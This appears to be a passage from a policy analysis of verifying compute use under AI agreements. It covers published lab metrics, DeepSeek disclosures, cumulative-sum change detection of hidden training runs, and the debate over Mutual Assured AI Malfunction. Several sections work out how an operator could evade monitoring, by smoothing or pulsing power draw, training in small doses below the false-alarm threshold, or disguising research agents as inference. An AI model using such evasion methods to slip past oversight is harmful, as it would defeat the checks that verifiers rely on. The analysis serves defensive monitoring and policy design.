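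Outside reviewers have already found problems in a company's reports about itself. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey's small sample and framing. In November, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could judge this because it had also seen a private version of the report and other internal data. A rival government would see only the redacted conclusion, and it would come from an organisation invited in by a company in the adversary's country.

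### Measures that laboratories publish

Anthropic's agent count and automation index give some indication of how much research its chips support, but not of how the company divides the chips among uses. The compute figure it released covers safety work, which used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, and doesn't show how much went to training, agents or customers. Anthropic also expects its measures to shift if developers agree to slow down, so a change in them could have several causes.

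OpenAI's late-2026 series on its base models comes closer to measuring algorithmic progress. It uses log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, but no model can reach that on real text, which is partly unpredictable. OpenAI's main test text is its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token.

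Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce major results on open problems in mathematics. He expects more new capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on scores they will not pass until they can monitor their models better. He published the series even though it shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

A better pre-training algorithm lowers the score even if the chips' load doesn't change, and a larger training run lowers it too. An outsider would need to know how much compute was used for each model to tell these effects apart, and OpenAI rarely discloses that. Pachocki attributes only a smaller part of the 2026 improvement to automated research, though he says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

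The score leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI acknowledges. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that period, mainly through training after the base model was complete, so a monitor who relied on the score alone would have concluded that the company had stalled.

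Comparing companies is harder still, because they use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokens. It reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports doubts from Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

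An operator planning a dash could publish an old model's score or stop publishing. A verifier with access to the model could check the score with far less computation than repeating part of a training run, because the test needs only forward passes over a fixed text. The verifier would have to choose the text and keep it secret so that the operator couldn't train on it. It would also need to know that the operator had handed over its best model.

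### How early outsiders knew about DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. AI Frontiers describes it as an unexpected breakthrough that shocked financial markets and the technology industry. Much of the efficiency behind R1 was already public. R1 was a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, which the company had released in late December 2024 with a technical report that gave the size of the cluster and the training time, about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on that cluster. DeepSeek's May 2024 paper on the previous model, V2, had described some of the main design ideas. An attentive reader could therefore have known the direction of the work about eight months before R1, and V3's efficiency about four weeks before.

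There appears to be no public evidence that outsiders knew V3's training efficiency before DeepSeek reported it. By then the run was over, so a rival hoping to respond during training would have had no warning.

It is less clear what intelligence agencies knew. AI Frontiers quotes The Cipher Brief, an intelligence news site, which inferred from officials' surprise that the agencies had not warned them. The inference is weak, because officials may have overlooked a warning or had reasons not to mention one. If there was no warning in January, secrecy does not explain why, because the V3 report had been online for weeks.

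Other claims, such as SemiAnalysis's larger estimate of how many chips DeepSeek had, came only after the release. Outsiders could test the models' abilities immediately because DeepSeek had released the weights. The amount of compute is harder to confirm, and the information about it still comes largely from DeepSeek.

DeepSeek did not disclose the size and cost of R1's own reinforcement learning until September 2025, eight months after it released the model, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. The company reported using 512 H800s at a cost of $294,000, excluding the cost of V3. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this was about 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on those chips. The job would have occupied about 5% of the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek.

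## Detecting a change of use and acting on the alarm

The detectors described so far classify single recordings, such as five minutes of power readings. A verifier that watches a site for years receives 288 five-minute windows a day, and the operator may move its chips to training at any time. The verifier has to detect the change soon after it happens, without raising many false alarms before then.

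### From single recordings to a continuous watch

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) trace it to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. It ignores earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect a small change. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's example, the average of a stream of random numbers shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is not visible on a graph, but a method that accumulates evidence detected it after about 500 numbers.

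Classifying a recording and watching continuously for a change also need different measures of error. A classifier has a false-alarm rate per recording. A verifier that never stops watching will eventually get a false alarm from almost any useful test, so statisticians use the average time between false alarms. They then look for the test with the shortest detection delay for a given average time between false alarms.

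A test that works well on a recording of known length can fail in continuous monitoring. Kimpson and colleagues tested their method, which multiplies evidence from successive windows, on runs that filled the whole observed day. At an innocent site, the product shrinks by nearly a fifth in a typical window. After 30 innocent days, it would be so small that even the most obvious training run would take about 39 hours to trigger the alarm, instead of ten minutes. The verifier can avoid this by restarting the test every day or by using a test that discounts long innocent periods.

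### The cumulative-sum test

Page's cumulative-sum test keeps a running total and never lets it fall below zero. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) writes the rule in essentially this form:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

score = ln( probability of this result if the site is training / probability if it is innocent )

Suppose the detector flags 1% of windows at an innocent site and 20% of windows during hidden training. A flagged window then scores ln(0.20/0.01), or about +3.0, and an unflagged one scores ln(0.80/0.99), or about −0.21. At an innocent site the total stays near zero because 99 windows in 100 push it down. Once hidden training starts, the total rises by an average of 0.43 per window. This average is the information per window:

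I = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the share of windows that the detector flags at an innocent site and p₁ is the share it flags during hidden training. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) sets the alarm threshold at the natural logarithm of the average time between false alarms, counted in windows. Since the total climbs by I per window, the delay in windows is approximately

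delay = ln(mean time between false alarms) / I

The statistician George Moustakides proved that no other test with the same interval between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. His proof assumes that the windows are independent and that the verifier knows both p₀ and p₁.

### How long the alarm takes

Suppose the verifier accepts one false alarm per site every ten years. Ten years contain about 1.05 million five-minute windows, and the natural logarithm of that number is 13.9.

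| Windows the detector flags during hidden training | Score of a flagged window | Information per window | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +3.0 | 0.43 | 2.7 hours |
| 4% | +1.4 | 0.026 | 1.9 days |
| 2% | +0.7 | 0.0039 | 12 days |

Unconcealed training would set off the alarm in under half an hour, because the power detector flags almost every window and five flags in a row are enough. The low rates in the table are typical of the two concealment methods that worked best in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. With the higher-overhead method, the detector flagged only 8% to 20% of windows if the run pulsed faster than about 1.1 times a second. With the lower-overhead method, it flagged 1% to 7% of windows if the run pulsed 0.9 to 1.3 times a second. If the detector flags 1% of windows whether or not a training run is under way, I is zero and the verifier learns nothing however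 long it watches.

Making false alarms rarer delays detection only slightly. Allowing one false alarm per century instead of one per decade raises the threshold by 2.3, which adds 27 minutes to the delay at a 20% flag rate and two days at 2%.

For weak signals the simple formula is pessimistic. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that two older approximations become exact as the change gets smaller. For a threshold h, they are

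mean time between false alarms = (eʰ − h − 1) / I₀

delay = (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / I

where I₀ is the average amount by which an innocent window's score falls below zero. In the 2% case I₀ is about 0.0031, and a threshold of 13.9 would give a false alarm only about once in 3,200 years. A threshold of 8.1 is enough for one in ten years, and it cuts the delay from 12 days to about 6.

The verifier also has to choose p₁ before it knows how the operator will hide training. If it tunes the scores for a 20% flag rate and the true rate is 4%, the total tends to fall even during training, because the penalty for each unflagged window is too large. The alarm then sounds only when several flags fall close together, which takes about two weeks on average instead of 1.9 days. Scores tuned for 2% would still work if the true rate were 20%, but they would take about 9 hours instead of 2.7. The verifier can avoid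 this choice by running three totals side by side, one for each row of the table. Raising each threshold by ln 3 keeps the overall false-alarm rate the same and lengthens the delays by about 8%.

#### An operator that trains in small doses

An operator that knows the interval between false alarms can use it to delay detection. Ramtin and colleagues study an adversary that makes its change smaller as the verifier demands a longer interval. If the adversary keeps the information per window at about one divided by the interval, the detection delay grows in proportion to the interval rather than to its logarithm.

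Suppose the operator trains in only about one window in 1,400, chosen at random. The detector flags 20% of those windows, so the overall flag rate rises from 1% to 1.014%. By the formulas of Ramtin and colleagues, the alarm would take 4.6 years on average. The operator would complete only about 29 hours of training in that time, compared with 2.7 hours before the alarm if it trained without pause. Both are far less than the 2,016 hours in an 84-day run.

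Ramtin and colleagues assume the verifier's scores exactly match the operator's choice. A real verifier would not know to look for 1.014%, so more would go undetected, perhaps enough for a fine-tuning job. The operator would need to be patient, so this approach hardly suits an operator in a hurry.

### When windows are not independent

The formulas assume that windows are independent, but innocent work comes in long stretches. Suppose a company tests its models every night by running a large batch of questions for three hours, and the batch happens to have a training-like rhythm. The detector flags 36 windows in a row. If the windows were independent, the probability of five consecutive flags at an innocent site would be one in ten billion. Instead, the batch produces them every night, and the alarm sounds 25 minutes after it starts.

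Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms at a real site could stay correlated for weeks, for example because of a persistent background load. Their simulated innocent days cannot include causes of correlation that nobody has thought of.

Correlation between results lengthens the delay even when the site is honest. Suppose each result repeats for ten windows, or 50 minutes, before a new one is drawn. The verifier then has a tenth as many independent results, and the delay rises from 2.7 hours to about 22 hours at a 20% flag rate and from 12 days to about 103 days at 2%. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe tests that model the correlation, which could reduce the added delay. To use them, the verifier needs to know how the site's load behaves over time when nobody is training, so it would want months of records from a period when it was sure of that.

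### Most alarms will be false

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable at one site can produce too many false alarms for a verifier with many sites. Suppose a verifier watches 100 sites and runs a fresh test on each one every day, and each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. It would get 100 × 365 × 0.001, or about 36, false alarms a year. If a real dash occurs at one of the sites every five years and the test always catches it, there are about 180 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm has roughly a 0.5% chance of being real.

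The cumulative-sum test, set to give one false alarm per site every ten years, would do better. Across 100 sites it would give ten false alarms a year, which is still 50 for each real dash.

A second signal makes alarms more reliable if its errors differ from the first signal's. Suppose it supports 1% of false alarms and 90% of real ones. The 36 false alarms a year then fall to about 0.37, compared with 0.18 real ones, so an alarm that both signals support has about a one in three chance of being real. If an inspection with the same error rates also supports the alarm, the chance rises to about 98%. But the second signal and the inspection each miss a tenth of real dashes, so together they catch only 81% of those that set off the first alarm.

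The second signal has to fail for different reasons than the first. An evaluation batch that sets off a false alarm at the site's power meter could also set one off at a current probe on a chip, since both respond to the electrical load. If the second signal gave a false alarm in half of these cases, about 18 false alarms a year would remain and the chance that an alarm was real would be only about 1%. A record of the model's weights would work better alongside the meter, because an evaluation leaves the weights unchanged.

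How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response to each one. Thirty-six inspections a year would be inconvenient but manageable, provided the agreement treated them as routine and not as accusations. If the verifier checked the second signal first, it would need to inspect only about once every two years. A state that responded to the first alarm with sabotage would attack about 180 innocent sites for each real dash.

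### Warning time

Warning time is what remains of a dash after detection, confirmation and decision:

warning time = duration − detection delay − confirmation − decision

The table assumes a slow case and a fast case for the last two terms, confirmation time and decision time, because no agreement exists from which to measure them. In the slow case, the verifier takes a week to confirm an alarm, and governments take another week to decide on a response. In the fast case, confirmation takes two days and the decision takes one, because inspectors already work at the site and the parties have agreed on the response beforehand. The concealed runs use the hiding method that adds less compute, 93%, and the detector flags 2% of their windows.

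| Dash | Duration (days) | Detection delay | Warning time, slow case (days) | Warning time, fast case (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of Grok 4's size on 200,000 H100s | 84 | Under an hour | 70 | 81 |
| The same run, concealed | 162 | 12 days | 136 | 147 |
| Run of Grok 4's size on a gigawatt site | 18 | Under an hour | 4 | 15 |
| The same run, concealed | 35 | 12 days | 9 | 20 |
| Improvement by reinforcement learning on a gigawatt site | 6 | Under an hour | None | 3 |
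| Improvement by fine-tuning on a gigawatt site | 2 | Under an hour | None | None |

The detection delays for the two improvement runs are optimistically short, because reinforcement learning produces a weaker periodic signal than the runs on which Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector.

In these examples, the verifier gets more warning when the operator hides the run. Hiding the 18-day run delays the alarm by 12 days but lengthens the run by 17, a gain of 5 days. This assumes the 93% penalty also applies to frontier models, which nobody has tested. If the operator can smooth its power draw with almost no slowdown, the meter may never raise an alarm, and the verifier would get no warning.

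For the larger runs, most of the lost time goes to confirming the alarm and deciding how to respond. Cutting the detection delay from an hour to a minute would gain nothing useful in the 18-day run, while having inspectors already in place could gain 11 days. Better detectors help most when the operator hides its activity well, or when the detectors make fewer mistakes, which shortens confirmation.

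Any response also has to take effect within the warning time. An order to stop the chips might take minutes if the verifier controls their licences. Sanctions could take months, which is longer than every warning time in the table except those for the concealed 162-day run.

### The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Without an agreement, a state that suspects a dash cannot send inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that such states would deter each other by threatening sabotage, a regime it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Unlike mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. The threats escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities.

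The main example of a project that would provoke sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their successors. Hendrycks has called a fleet of thousands of AIs doing such research a red line. He expected a recursion to take months and to be noticeable to rivals.

Three critics objected to the proposal, partly over whether a state could tell when the line had been crossed. AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, published one of the critiques and later his reply.

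#### Whether rivals can see in time

AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that a state could not see a rival's progress clearly or quickly enough. It cited the problem of relying on chip counts and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI rises to superhuman ability within minutes, hours or days. In a takeoff that fast, the 2.7-hour delay in the table could be too long, and no government would have time to confirm the alarm and decide how to respond. The objection is weaker if the dash is a training run on existing chips, since large runs last weeks even on a gigawatt site.

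But every delay in the table requires a meter on the operator's cable, which a rival state does not have. Suppose the state relies on one heat image a day and, generously, that its analysts flag 1% of images of an innocent site and 20% of images during a dash. For ten years of images, about 3,650, the formula gives a delay of 19 days, by which time the 18-day run would be over. If analysts flagged only 4% of images during a dash, the delay would be about 10 months. No published test suggests that heat images can reach even 4%, so the critique is correct about speed for a state without access.

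A false alarm could lead a state to attack an innocent site. AI Frontiers describes a state that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough and must choose between waiting for better information and attacking. If its leaders think missing a real dash would be 200 times as bad as attacking an innocent site, they would consider an attack justified even if only about one alarm in 180 were real. The rival can work this out too, which gives it a reason to strike first. The state's first step therefore matters a great deal, because a demand for an explanation does little harm if the alarm is false, while a missile strike could start a war.

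#### Whether red lines can be monitored

*Refining MAIM* (2025), part of a MIRI essay series that represents its individual authors' views, argues that deterrence has several general conditions. Among other things, a rival must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the red line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor that line. The essay argues that a red line at automated research fails because it is too close to the danger. The same agents can write ordinary software one day and do forbidden research the next, so the state would have very little time to act after noticing the change.

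The change may also be too gradual for any single step to justify a response. AI might do a little more of a laboratory's research each month, without any one month looking like a violation. As with small doses of training, detection takes very long when each step is small compared with normal variation. Small doses of training add up to very little training, which limits the problem, but small increases in automation have no such limit because each one can remain in place and speed up the work that follows.

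A power meter does no better. Research agents run as inference, so if their load looks like that of customers' requests, I is close to zero and the detection delay has no upper bound. MIRI's objection therefore holds for a red line at automated research. It is too strong for a red line at large synchronised training runs, which a verifier with a meter could detect within days unless the operator had smoothed the load. MIRI did not consider that narrower red line, which would not cover automated research.

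MIRI also considers the proposal circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not depend on spies. But the threat is credible only if a state can already detect violations, which requires the inspections.

#### The reply

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) responded to the claim that a recursion could be over in days or weeks by noting that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at "months to years". If a recursion takes three months, a state that needs 12 days to detect it through inspections and two weeks to respond would still have about two months left. This answers the objection about duration, but they do not identify the signal that would show a recursion had begun. No meter can distinguish research agents from customer service, so the state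 would depend on spies or staff to detect the recursion within 12 days.

They argued that deterrence can work without precise red lines. US generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies. The comparison supports their point about how threats influence behaviour, but it does not address detection. A country notices at once when its power grid fails, but it may see no change when a rival moves 200,000 chips to training. Vague red lines could also cause more false alarms, because more kinds of innocent work would fall near the limit.

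Their answer to the circularity is that the process happens in stages. Deterrence can start with each state's own espionage, and the pressure from deterrence can then lead rivals to accept inspection. This is politically plausible, since states rarely volunteer for inspection. But it puts the most dangerous period first, when states are making threats on the weakest evidence and false alarms are hardest to check.

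Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence unstable, with or without MAIM. They propose escalation ladders and continuing talks about red lines to reduce that instability. Escalation ladders are their strongest answer to the base-rate problem, because a state that begins with a warning or a demand for information can act on a one-in-three chance without doing much harm, and can save the severe steps for an alarm that several independent sources support. But this helps only if there is enough time. If each of three steps took a week, the 18-day run would finish during the last one.

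#### What sabotage would achieve

Even a timely alarm is of little use if sabotage hardly slows the project. MIRI notes that developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one after an attack. It also says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of the chips in the 84-day example, the rest would finish about ten days late.

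Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects are vulnerable because their data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, and because the supply chain for the best hardware is fragile. They add that sabotage can be useful without stopping a rival, because a project that has to protect itself spends money and effort it could have put into research. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also objected that a state may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because the aim is to disable the project, not to punish its owner. But a state that cannot tell sabotage from an accident cannot read the early steps on the ladder as warnings, so an unattributed attack would lose part of the purpose they give it.

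MIRI instead proposes moving the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. States can observe both far more easily than a change of use, and new construction gives months or years of warning. But a rule that covered only new chips and clusters would leave operators with plenty of existing chips to repurpose, since the 200,000 in the worked example are about 1% of the world's AI compute. To prevent this, the red line would have to cover installed clusters as well, and states would have to break them up or open them to inspectors.
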